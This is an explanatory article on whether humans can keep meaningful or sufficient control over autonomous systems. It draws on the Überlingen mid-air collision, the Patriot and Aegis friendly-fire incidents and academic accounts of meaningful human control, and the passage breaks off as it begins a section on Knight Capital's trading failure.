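# Can humans always keep sufficient control over autonomous systems?

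## What human control means, and why it may not always be possible

Human control over autonomous systems is people's ability to direct, correct or stop them. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a human directing each one. Air defence batteries, trading programs, driverless cars and AI agents that write and run software fit this description to some degree.

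Laws, military directives and company policies often require that a person stay in control of autonomous systems. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Legislators hope that someone will step in when the machine goes wrong and that someone will be responsible for the result. It is less clear whether people can always meet this requirement. A machine may act too fast, too often or too opaquely for a person to follow. A company or state that slows its machines so that people can keep up may also fall behind a rival that does not.

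Civil aviation faced this difficulty early because airliners have carried automatic collision warnings since around 1990, while human controllers on the ground still direct traffic.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane converged at the same height near Überlingen, Germany. One air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Both aircraft also carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft, computes how soon two flight paths will meet, and sounds an instruction to climb or descend if the gap becomes too small. The two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

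*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs what followed to the second. At 21:34:42 (UTC) both units sounded a first alert about nearby traffic. Seven seconds later the controller, who had noticed the conflict late, ordered the Tupolev crew to descend quickly. Seven seconds after that, just as the crew began to comply, their TCAS sounded "climb, climb" and the Boeing's sounded "descend, descend". A copilot in the Tupolev, who had no duties on that flight, pointed out the contradiction. The captain in charge answered that the controller was "guiding us down". The controller repeated his order, and the Tupolev kept descending. The Boeing crew, who had received no order from Zurich, followed their warning and descended too. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the climb and descend warnings, and all 71 people on board died.

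The controller was working under poor conditions. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. A late arrival at another airport forced him to move between two radar screens about ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision alert on his display. It had also disabled the telephones, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger on his own screen rang three times without getting through. The Zurich controller told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. He did not know that either crew had received a warning.

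Both crews followed their training. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US aviation regulator's study of the accident, the Tupolev's operations manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS, while the Boeing operator's manual ranked TCAS above the controller. The manufacturer's guide for pilots was ambiguous and in places described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. The FAA concluded that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed their TCAS warnings. They collided because the Tupolev crew obeyed the human controller while the Boeing crew obeyed the automated warning, and neither crew knew what the other was doing.

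Pilots were already meant to follow the warning when a controller contradicted it, under 1997 training objectives that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, quoted in a letter to governments in August 2002 (ICAO, 2002). But the rules were unclear, and training did not match them. Under new wording that took effect in 2003, pilots are to follow the warning "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction, and are never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction (ICAO, 2003). There is an exception for cases where following the warning would itself endanger the aircraft. The rule exists because a controller may not know that a warning has sounded, and may contradict it without realising, according to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003).

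An earlier near miss formally triggered the change. In January 2001, a controller in Tokyo confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. The 747's TCAS then sounded "climb", but the crew obeyed the controller. The plane narrowly missed a DC-10, which was descending in response to its own TCAS warning.

These two events show that, contrary to a common assumption, giving a human the last word does not always make a system safer. They cannot establish how often human instructions do harm, and controllers still keep aircraft apart in all ordinary traffic. But for the final half-minute before a possible collision, regulators gave priority to the machine because it had more information and could act in time.

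### In, on and off the loop

Engineers and lawyers usually describe the human role by reference to a loop, the cycle in which a system observes, decides and acts.

- With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the action.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.
- With a human off the loop, nobody can guide or stop the system once someone has started it.

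These terms are useful shorthand for a person's place in a process, but they reveal little about what that person can achieve. The airline pilot under the 2003 rule fits them awkwardly. The pilot is in the loop, because nothing happens until the pilot moves the controls, but the rule leaves almost no room for judgment.

In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) proposed a distinction between direct and indirect control. They found both kinds when they compared US rules for autonomous weapons with US rules for driverless vehicles. Direct control, which they call a "finger on the button", means that a person gives or overrides a command while the system operates. Indirect control works by design, which means that before the system is used, people decide what it can do, test whether it does so reliably, review whether it is lawful and train those who will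 use it. In plainer terms, these are control in the moment (approving, correcting or stopping a system while it acts) and control in advance (design, testing, limits on use and the decision to deploy).

Firlej and Taeihagh imagined two weapons to show where the distinction becomes difficult. With Weapon A, a human helps define which targets the weapon may select and engage, but the weapon chooses the specific target and nobody can override it afterwards. The human is off the loop. Weapon B works the same way, except that a human can veto the attack within a very short time. The human is nominally on the loop, but whether they actually control the weapon depends on factors such as how long the veto stays open, what the operator can see, and what the enemy is doing. If the enemy's weapon is also autonomous and no one on that side will pause it, the operator of Weapon B has to weigh any delay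 against the risk of destruction.

The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which Firlej and Taeihagh examined, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but did not define the appropriate level or give guidance on when an operator should override the system. It also allowed officials to waive most requirements in cases of "urgent military operational need", another undefined phrase, leaving only the legal review of a new weapon binding. Control by design is further limited because nobody can exhaustively test software that keeps learning after its release, a point Firlej and Taeihagh took from the US military's own studies. So when humans lack control over a system in the moment, we cannot assume that they established it in advance. Doing so takes work, and for some systems the methods are still immature.

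### What makes control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate on autonomous weapons with *Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. *Killer Robots* criticised an ambiguity in British policy. Ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control, but in a 2011 doctrine note the Ministry of Defence had described an aircraft that fires on the basis of its own sensors as only "a small technical step" away, and potentially legal. Article 36 pointed out that some human always sets some parameters of a mission, so a promise of "human control" excludes almost nothing unless the term is defined further.

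It therefore asked for meaningful control over individual attacks, and named three minimum requirements. The people responsible must have adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting a target and the likely effects. A human must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. As the term came into wider use, people soon dropped the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's institute for disarmament research (UNIDIR), observed that it then became unclear whether people were to control the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. UNIDIR advised anyone using the phrase "meaningful human control" to state what humans should control.

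Later the same year, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), Article 36's memorandum for diplomats, gave an example that many later writers have repeated. A person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information, is in the loop but controls nothing important. The memorandum also gives an opposite case, sensor-fused weapons, which search an area for, say, the heat of a vehicle's engine and strike the first match. The commander chooses the area shortly before launch and cannot intervene afterwards. Article 36 argued that if the area is small and the time short, the commander can know what else is there (a tractor or a school bus also has a warm engine) and apply the law accordingly. This becomes less true as the area gets wider and the search longer.

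Five years later, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave a philosophical account of the same idea. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control their actions if the process that leads to them responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this theory from individual minds to people and machines taken together, and arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

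The tracking condition requires that the system respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must do so robustly, so that its behaviour would have changed appropriately if the facts had been different. Their example is an image classifier that separates wolves from huskies and scores well on its test pictures, but has learned to detect snow because most of the wolves were pictured in it. It would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. Such a system gives the right results while tracking the wrong property, and its users would find out only when conditions changed.

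The tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to at least one human involved in its design or use who can understand what the system is capable of and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The condition is modelled on the case of a drunk driver, who is in no state to choose well at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having started to drink. Tracing can fail even when everyone is competent and means well. For example, the programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Then no single person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it.

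On this account, designers, legislators and commanders can all be in control of a system, even if they are far away and acted long beforehand. A system can also be under meaningful control and still be used wrongly. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is guilty for that reason. People must still judge whose reasons are relevant and how reliable the tracking has to be, so those who agree on both conditions may disagree about whether a given system meets them.

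### What an overseer needs

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole arrangement of people and machines. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) asked what the individual on duty needs, and they proposed four conditions. They saw the main purpose of oversight as reducing risk.

Causal power means that the person can change what the system does or the effects it has. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a program that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard its output. A stop button that does not work provides only a "pseudo-option". Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. Self-control means being able to decide on a course of action and carry it through, which requires, among other things, sustained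 attention. Sterz and colleagues note that monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles may be so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk.

The case of the Zurich controller shows why the conditions must all be met at once. He had causal power, since the Tupolev crew obeyed him, and presumably the right intentions. But he lacked epistemic access, and he was dividing his attention between two screens. Because he had power without the knowledge he needed, intervening was worse than doing nothing.

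Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make a person morally responsible. On this view, an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. If they are right, an organisation cannot keep a human merely as someone to blame, because the deficiencies that make the person ineffective also weaken the grounds for blame. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on drone oversight that fits this argument. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash, than participants who had one. The finding concerns how people perceived their role and does not show how well they would have prevented a crash.

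### The argument against constant control

With these conditions in place, the case against demanding human control at every moment can be set out in four steps.

1. To control a system in the moment, a person needs time, understanding, attention and the power to intervene.
2. Speed can remove the time, complexity the understanding, volume the attention, and a broken link the power.
3. Restoring what is missing usually means slowing the system down or using it less, and competition punishes those who do so.
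4. If a rule demands constant control all the same, it becomes a formality, a disguised ban or a broken rule.

The first step restates most of what Sterz and colleagues require and makes time explicit. Good intentions drop out, because no machine is too fast for those. The time condition can be written as an inequality:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ time available

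Over Überlingen, the aircraft collided 36 seconds after the two warnings. The designers of TCAS expected a crew to be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute within five seconds. The Boeing crew took about 14 seconds to reach that rate, still well within the 36 available. Pilots can respond this quickly because TCAS computes the direction and the rule requires them to comply, so they have very little to work out.

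The controller, by contrast, had too little time to intervene. He could learn of the warnings only by radio, and the Boeing crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the warning, when 13 seconds remained. He was busy at the other screen, but more diligence would not have helped at that point. His first order to the Tupolev had taken nearly eight seconds to speak. If a new order took as long, about five seconds would have been left for him to grasp the situation and decide to reverse his first order, and for the Tupolev crew to turn a descent into a climb. The 2003 rule satisfies the inequality because regulators made the decision beforehand, so almost no time is needed to decide during the emergency.

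The condition is necessary, of course, and not sufficient. The Tupolev crew had time to act correctly and were following the wrong rule.

The more decisions a person has to oversee in a shift, the less time they have for each. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses. The workshops involved only four groups of three people and set an artificial deadline, so they illustrate the problem but do not measure it. They do suggest that people with too many decisions to check will first give up on checking all of them.

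Complexity lengthens the time to understand, sometimes beyond any practical limit. It also makes people more likely to skip that stage and accept the machine's output even when it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A broken link, such as a dead telephone line or a jammed radio, makes the time to act infinite.

These obstacles differ in kind, though advocates of automation sometimes treat them as the same. Much of what went wrong in Zurich could have been fixed. The FAA later replayed the traffic in a simulator and found that the primary radar system would have raised the alarm early enough to keep the aircraft apart, but the backup system had no such alarm. A second controller at the desk, working telephones and a working alert might well have saved everyone without requiring anyone to react faster. Only the problems of the last half-minute could not have been fixed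 on the controller's side. It is worth asking how much of the difficulty comes from the machine and how much from staffing and maintenance before concluding that human control of a system is impossible.

The third step, on competition, varies most between fields. No airline gains by ignoring collision warnings, and governments widely supported the amended rules, which took effect almost seventeen months after the accident. War is the opposite case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note a warning by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, that the military advantage of speed may influence how much human judgment commanders consider acceptable. Two armies may both prefer a world in which humans approve each strike, yet each may still gain by being the first to stop requiring that approval. Business lies in between, since customers and regulators can punish a firm for being careless as well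 as for being slow.

The fourth step is that a rule people cannot meet becomes a formality, a disguised ban or a broken rule. It is a formality when the operator presses the button whenever the light comes on. This can be worse than having no rule, because everyone else relies on a safeguard that does not exist. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the result as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. The rule becomes a disguised ban if officials enforce it strictly and the system is useful only at speeds no human can match. Some people want such a ban, which is a coherent position, and Article 36 openly asked for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. The problem is when legislators prohibit something without noticing, or tell the public that they have permitted it safely. The most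 common outcome is probably that people break the rule, and this tends to happen gradually. In Zurich, letting one of two night controllers rest had become normal long before the night of the collision.

### Constant control and sufficient control

Many specialists would object that, even so, some form of human control is always possible, and that the question is which form. Researchers in the University of York's Assuring Autonomy programme and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson have both argued this. People build these systems, choose where to use them and can decline to use them, and somebody chooses to start even a machine that nobody can stop in mid-action.

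Commanders can exercise some control over a weapon before launch. They cannot control a sensor-fused munition once it is launched, but choosing a small area and a short time limits what it will hit. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that autonomous weapons can remain under sufficient control with no operator involved in the attack itself, if commanders follow proper targeting procedures beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with him that control does not require somebody close by in space and time, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. A commander would have to know the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, its resistance to tampering and the training of its operators, and may not be able to judge all of these. Others reject the view that control before launch can be enough. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against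 autonomous weapons, holds that a human must make a decision close to the time of each attack.

The objection also risks making the word "control" too broad to be useful. If any human influence at any stage counts, then every system is under control, which was Article 36's complaint about the British promise. Tracking and tracing help avoid this problem because control in advance can fail either test. A system fails tracking if it behaves well only under test conditions, and it fails tracing if no responsible person understands its limits.

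Distinguishing constant control from sufficient control narrows the disagreement. Constant control means that a person can approve, correct or stop every action at the moment it happens. Sufficient control means that people have enough influence, at whatever stage, to keep the risk acceptable, and that someone understands the system well enough to answer for it. The four-step argument succeeds against constant control where its premises hold, but it does not show that sufficient control is impossible. The reply that some control is always possible does not show that the available control is sufficient. People have to establish that for each use, and where they cannot, the remaining option is to leave the system switched off.

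Several arrangements can take the place of constant control, or reduce the need for it.

- People can set limits in advance on where, when, for how long and how far a system may act, as the commander does with a sensor-fused weapon.
- Under shared control, human and machine each hold part of a task, with a rule for who prevails when they disagree; the 2003 rule on collision warnings is one example, and another, which Sterz and colleagues describe, is a classifier that settles clear cases by itself and passes a case to a human when more than one answer remains plausible.
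- Staged oversight starts with strict supervision and loosens it only as the system's record justifies.
- Collaborative governance divides responsibility for control among developers, deployers, operators and regulators, so that, in the terms of Gaube and colleagues, one person corrects single outputs in real time while others watch for patterns over weeks or enforce legal duties.
- Proactive governance puts rules, tests, limits and stopping points in place before a system causes harm, which aviation failed to do when seventeen months passed between the near miss over Japan and the collision over Überlingen without a clarified rule.
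- Other arrangements give people more time, by warning them earlier, slowing the process down or making an action reversible.

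## Air defence: deciding in seconds

An air defence system uses radar to detect aircraft and missiles, and shoots down those that threaten the place it protects. Its crew may have as little time to decide as the pilots over Überlingen had. A pilot who obeys a false collision warning usually loses a little height, but a crew that fires on a false alarm may kill its own side's airmen or a plane full of passengers. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that at least 89 states operate such systems, which can generally be set to fire without a person approving each shot. Patriot, which the US Army first fielded in 1984, is one of the best documented.

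### From radar echo to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where the crew sit. An engagement goes through five steps.

1. The radar finds an object and follows it, producing a track (a running record of its position, speed and course). Patriot can reportedly follow up to 100 tracks and guide nine missiles at once.
2. The computer compares the track with stored profiles and classifies it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile, a cruise missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The battery also sends a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically.
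3. The crew see the result as a symbol on a screen. They add what they know from elsewhere, such as a call from headquarters, and apply their rules of engagement, the orders that state when they may fire.
4. The computer ranks the threats and selects a launcher.
5. The missile launches and steers towards the target. The crew can still abort it in flight.

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises the launch, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop.

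John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he reports that one of the contractor's engineers told him they had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, among friendly aircraft, where a wrong classification is far more likely. Early studies Hawley worked on suggested that the software was too "brittle" to use against ordinary aircraft, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. The Army at first told crews to leave the automatic mode off.

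That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched on Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Officials claimed that Patriot had destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report later put the success rate below 9 per cent, but by then the Army had come to trust the automatic mode.

There was a good reason to want one. The time available for a decision about an incoming missile is roughly:

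time available = (detection distance − interception distance) ÷ missile speed − interceptor's flight time

Suppose, for illustration, that a ballistic missile flies straight at a Patriot battery at 1.5 kilometres per second, and that the interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach it. Bode and Watts give Patriot's radar range as 150 kilometres and its range against ballistic missiles as 20 kilometres. A missile detected at 150 kilometres takes about 87 seconds to come within the interceptor's range. The interceptor's flight takes up 20 of those seconds, which leaves 67 for the computer and the crew together. If the radar detects the missile at 80 kilometres, they have 20 seconds. If six missiles arrive together, even 67 seconds allows only about 11 seconds for each.

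An operator with a minute to respond can decide whether to press a button, but can't find out much that the screen doesn't show. Operators of the guns and short-range missiles that form the last defence of a ship or base have far less time. For several of these weapons, Bode and Watts found reported times of around six seconds from detecting a target to firing at it in automatic mode.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

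In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the findings of the British board of inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their system displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

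The board did not report which mode the battery was in, but it described the crew as launching the missile. So a human did decide to fire, based almost entirely on the machine's classification. The programmers had based the profile for anti-radiation missiles on the many types in use worldwide, rather than on those Iraq was known to have, and the descending Tornado fitted that profile. The crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but their training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it, though waiting could have killed them if the threat had been a real missile.

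Other causes had little to do with speed. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could have sent a second, simpler kind of IFF query, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. Planners had also routed returning aircraft without considering where the Patriot batteries were.

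Commanders responded by ordering the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but no missile could fire until someone made a launcher ready, which gave people a chance to check each target again. On 2 April, with this precaution in place, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

There are two accounts of how this happened. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing several batteries gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but did not know, or forgot under pressure, that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. In US Central Command's account, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004),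 two batteries and a command centre each mistook the aircraft for a missile and grew "increasingly confident" because their reports agreed. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

The two accounts disagree about whether anybody meant to fire, but in both, the extra human check was in place and failed. In Hawley's account, the officer did not understand what his order would do. In Central Command's account, three groups of people treated one another's mistake as independent confirmation.

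The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence over the whole war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage. The board blamed the friendly fire on poor IFF, weak links between air defence systems, and a "largely automatic" way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks. But in this war, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile Patriot engaged.

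That ratio matters even if the software is very reliable. At a hypothetical rate of one friendly aircraft mistaken for a missile in every 5,000 sorties, it would have raised about eight false alarms during the war, alongside nine real ones. An operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong almost half the time. The Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

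Hawley mostly blamed the Army for trusting the automation naively and failing to prepare crews to supervise a machine, which is a different job from operating one. The Army had cut training and the experience level of crews after 1991. Bode and Watts note that the officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case because he had not aborted the missiles in flight. Hawley considered this unfair hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action.

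### A correct display, misread

Fifteen years earlier, on 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and weapons, and this was the first time an Aegis cruiser had fought. The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The information from Aegis was largely correct, but the crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The captain decided to fire four minutes after the airliner appeared on the radar.

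According to Bode and Watts, the crew told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, while Aegis correctly showed it climbing. The mistake may have happened because Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, and the old number had gone to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change. An officer whose job included air defence could have found the error by checking the altitude on the display, but did not. The crew also sent radio warnings and took the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility, although the airliner's pilot was probably not listening on those channels.

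A nearby frigate, USS Sides, had the same radar data but no Aegis. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft. Four minutes were therefore enough for at least one captain to judge correctly, though his ship was not in the gun battle. The captain of the Vincennes also had a recent example of the opposite mistake. In May 1987 the captain of USS Stark had watched an Iraqi jet for an hour without firing, and its missiles killed 37 of his crew. The Navy then loosened its rules of engagement.

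Some analysts treat the Vincennes as a case of too little trust in a machine and Patriot as a case of too much. Bode and Watts prefer to explain both by the difficulty of working with a complex machine under stress. Their explanation seems to fit the confusion over track numbers, a design flaw that would have confused people in calmer conditions too. It explains less about the altitude error, since a crew member could have read the altitude correctly. A rule reserving the decision to fire for a human would not have changed the outcome on the Vincennes, because a human made that decision.

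### Judging each target or certifying the weapon

Bode and Watts, who study international relations, wanted to know whether such incidents reflected a wider pattern. They catalogued 28 air defence systems, of which 11 are short-range, 11 defend a wider area and six defend against ballistic missiles. For each system they recorded the automated functions and later upgrades. Where possible, they also recorded the response time in automatic mode and the number of targets the system can track or engage at once, as rough indicators of how much a human could contribute. They then examined human decisions in the Vincennes and Patriot cases and in the shooting down of two other airliners, over Ukraine in 2014 and Tehran in 2020.

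Bode and Watts concluded that decades of small upgrades had left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Operators mostly watch and may have a few seconds to veto the machine's decision, yet they have to recognise when it is wrong, which is hard when a system like Patriot uses more than 3.5 million lines of code to manage an air battle. Bode and Watts also argue that militaries have come to accept this reduced role as normal without debating it.

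The catalogue supports the claim about speed better than the claim about control. Its figures come from public sources, including manufacturers' advertising, and Bode and Watts call the entries indicative. The rules under which crews use the automatic modes are mostly secret. The four case studies are all disasters, so they show how supervision fails but not how often. Any estimate of the failure rate would also have to count Patriot's eight clear successes against ballistic missiles in 2003.

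Bode and Watts propose three conditions for control at the point of use, in addition to the power to abort an attack:

- The operator understands how the system selects targets and where its known weaknesses lie.
- The operator understands the situation well enough to judge the target.
- The operator can scrutinise the machine's decision instead of simply trusting it.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all three conditions, and the Army could have fixed much of this. It could have told them about the software's known classification problems, delivered their communications equipment and trained them to look for false alarms. Better preparation would help less against a salvo of ballistic missiles, because nobody can scrutinise six targets separately in a minute. Bode and Watts want these conditions to become hard limits in international law. Applying them strictly to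 every target would in effect prohibit the automatic mode where it is most useful.

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, points out in the essay *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react. Stress and time pressure also make people overlook relevant information. In 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. Cummings considers it misleading to call decisions under such conditions meaningful control, and proposes "meaningful human certification" instead.

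Cummings proposes two layers of certification. Senior people would first certify that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. The weapon's makers and military users would then have to prove, through rigorous testing, that it identifies and engages such targets better than humans would in similar circumstances. She would also end American manufacturers' legal protection against claims for battlefield accidents. She accepts that nobody yet knows how to certify software that relies on machine learning, and in 2019 she thought such software far too unreliable for moving targets.

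Her proposal concerns offensive weapons, and she mentions Patriot only as an automated defence that has the authority to fire because humans are too slow. But the idea could apply to defensive systems too, and the 2003 cases show two difficulties with it. The first is the amount of testing required. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or roughly one in 20,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a new version does better, testers would need about 60,000 representative flights without an error, more than the coalition flew in the war. Simulation can supply that many flights, but it covers only faults that somebody has thought to simulate, such as missing IFF codes.

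People may also ignore the results. The Defense Science Board noted that IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, and was puzzled that nobody had made sure it was properly fixed. Certification works only if somebody has the authority to keep a weapon that fails out of service or restrict its use.

### The F-15s over Kuwait

Automation is not necessarily to blame when air defences shoot down friendly aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Navy investigators found that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, according to the Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). During that time, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18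 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. The crew had the time and power to stop firing but lacked a clear picture of what they were shooting at.

On the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. US Central Command attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests missiles fired from the ground. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, people familiar with the incident said by the next day that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was probably responsible and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that a missing IFF reply does not by itself justify an attack, and that the pilot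 should then identify the other aircraft by sight.

Even so, *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), published in New Lines Magazine on 5 March, named a Patriot as the likely cause and presented the loss as a lesson about AI. In June, Iranian pilots claimed on state television that their own low-level raid had confused the Kuwaitis. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026), from the defence publisher Janes, reported this claim and said the account that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three aircraft was still uncorroborated. If that account is right, a pilot decided to fire, perhaps on bad information from others. These reports don't justify counting the case as a failure of automation.

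### What people could still decide

Judging each target separately is the part of human control that can be impossible in air defence. Crews have no time for it against a salvo of missiles or at the very short range of a ship's last defences. For a single aircraft, whether it is possible depends on the circumstances. The captain of the Sides judged correctly in about four minutes, and the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado might have done so in one minute with working communications and better training.

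Other decisions did not have to be made in seconds. Commanders choose the mode, and could have used the automatic mode only when they expected missile attacks. They decide when launchers are ready to fire. Planners can give returning aircraft safe corridors and keep them away from the batteries, and engineers can fit the target profiles to the weapons that the enemy has. Commanders also influence how much time a crew has. Aegis had a long-range radar partly to give its crew longer to judge, but the Vincennes lost that advantage by operating close to an airfield.

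CNA, a US military research organisation, found some evidence that making decisions earlier works (CNA, 2018). From 2009, coalition forces in Afghanistan put more effort into planning, for instance by establishing what normal civilian activity looked like before an operation. Civilian casualties fell, apparently without making the missions less effective. Soldiers and aircrew made most of these decisions, and automatic weapons were not involved, so the comparison with Patriot is loose.

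Requiring permission for every shot weakens the defence more. After the 2003 shootings, new rules required Patriot crews to get authorisation from an Air Force authority before each engagement. This took too long against ballistic missiles, and in Hawley's view the decision "took Patriot out of the fight". Restricting the automatic mode to missile attacks avoids that delay, as long as few aircraft are in the sky. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to bring missiles and aircraft at the same time, so that commanders would need the speed of the automatic mode when it put friendly pilots at most risk.

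## Automated trading: limits set before the market opens

Patriot was too slow to use against missiles when a person had to approve each shot, and stock markets have moved even further from approving each action. Trading programs, known as algorithms, decide what to buy or sell, when and at what price. The fastest react within microseconds (millionths of a second), while a person takes half a second, or 500,000 microseconds. Professional trading without algorithms is now an exception, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator.

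Speed matters because exchanges generally fill the best-priced order first and, among orders at the same price, the one that arrived first. Suppose a firm is offering a share at €10.00 when news makes it worth €10.05. A rival's program buys at €10.00 before anyone at the firm has finished reading the headline. If a person at the firm had to approve every order, the firm would miss profitable trades and lose money when rivals accepted its outdated offers.

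### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders ("parent" orders) into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains how the router malfunctioned on 1 August 2012.

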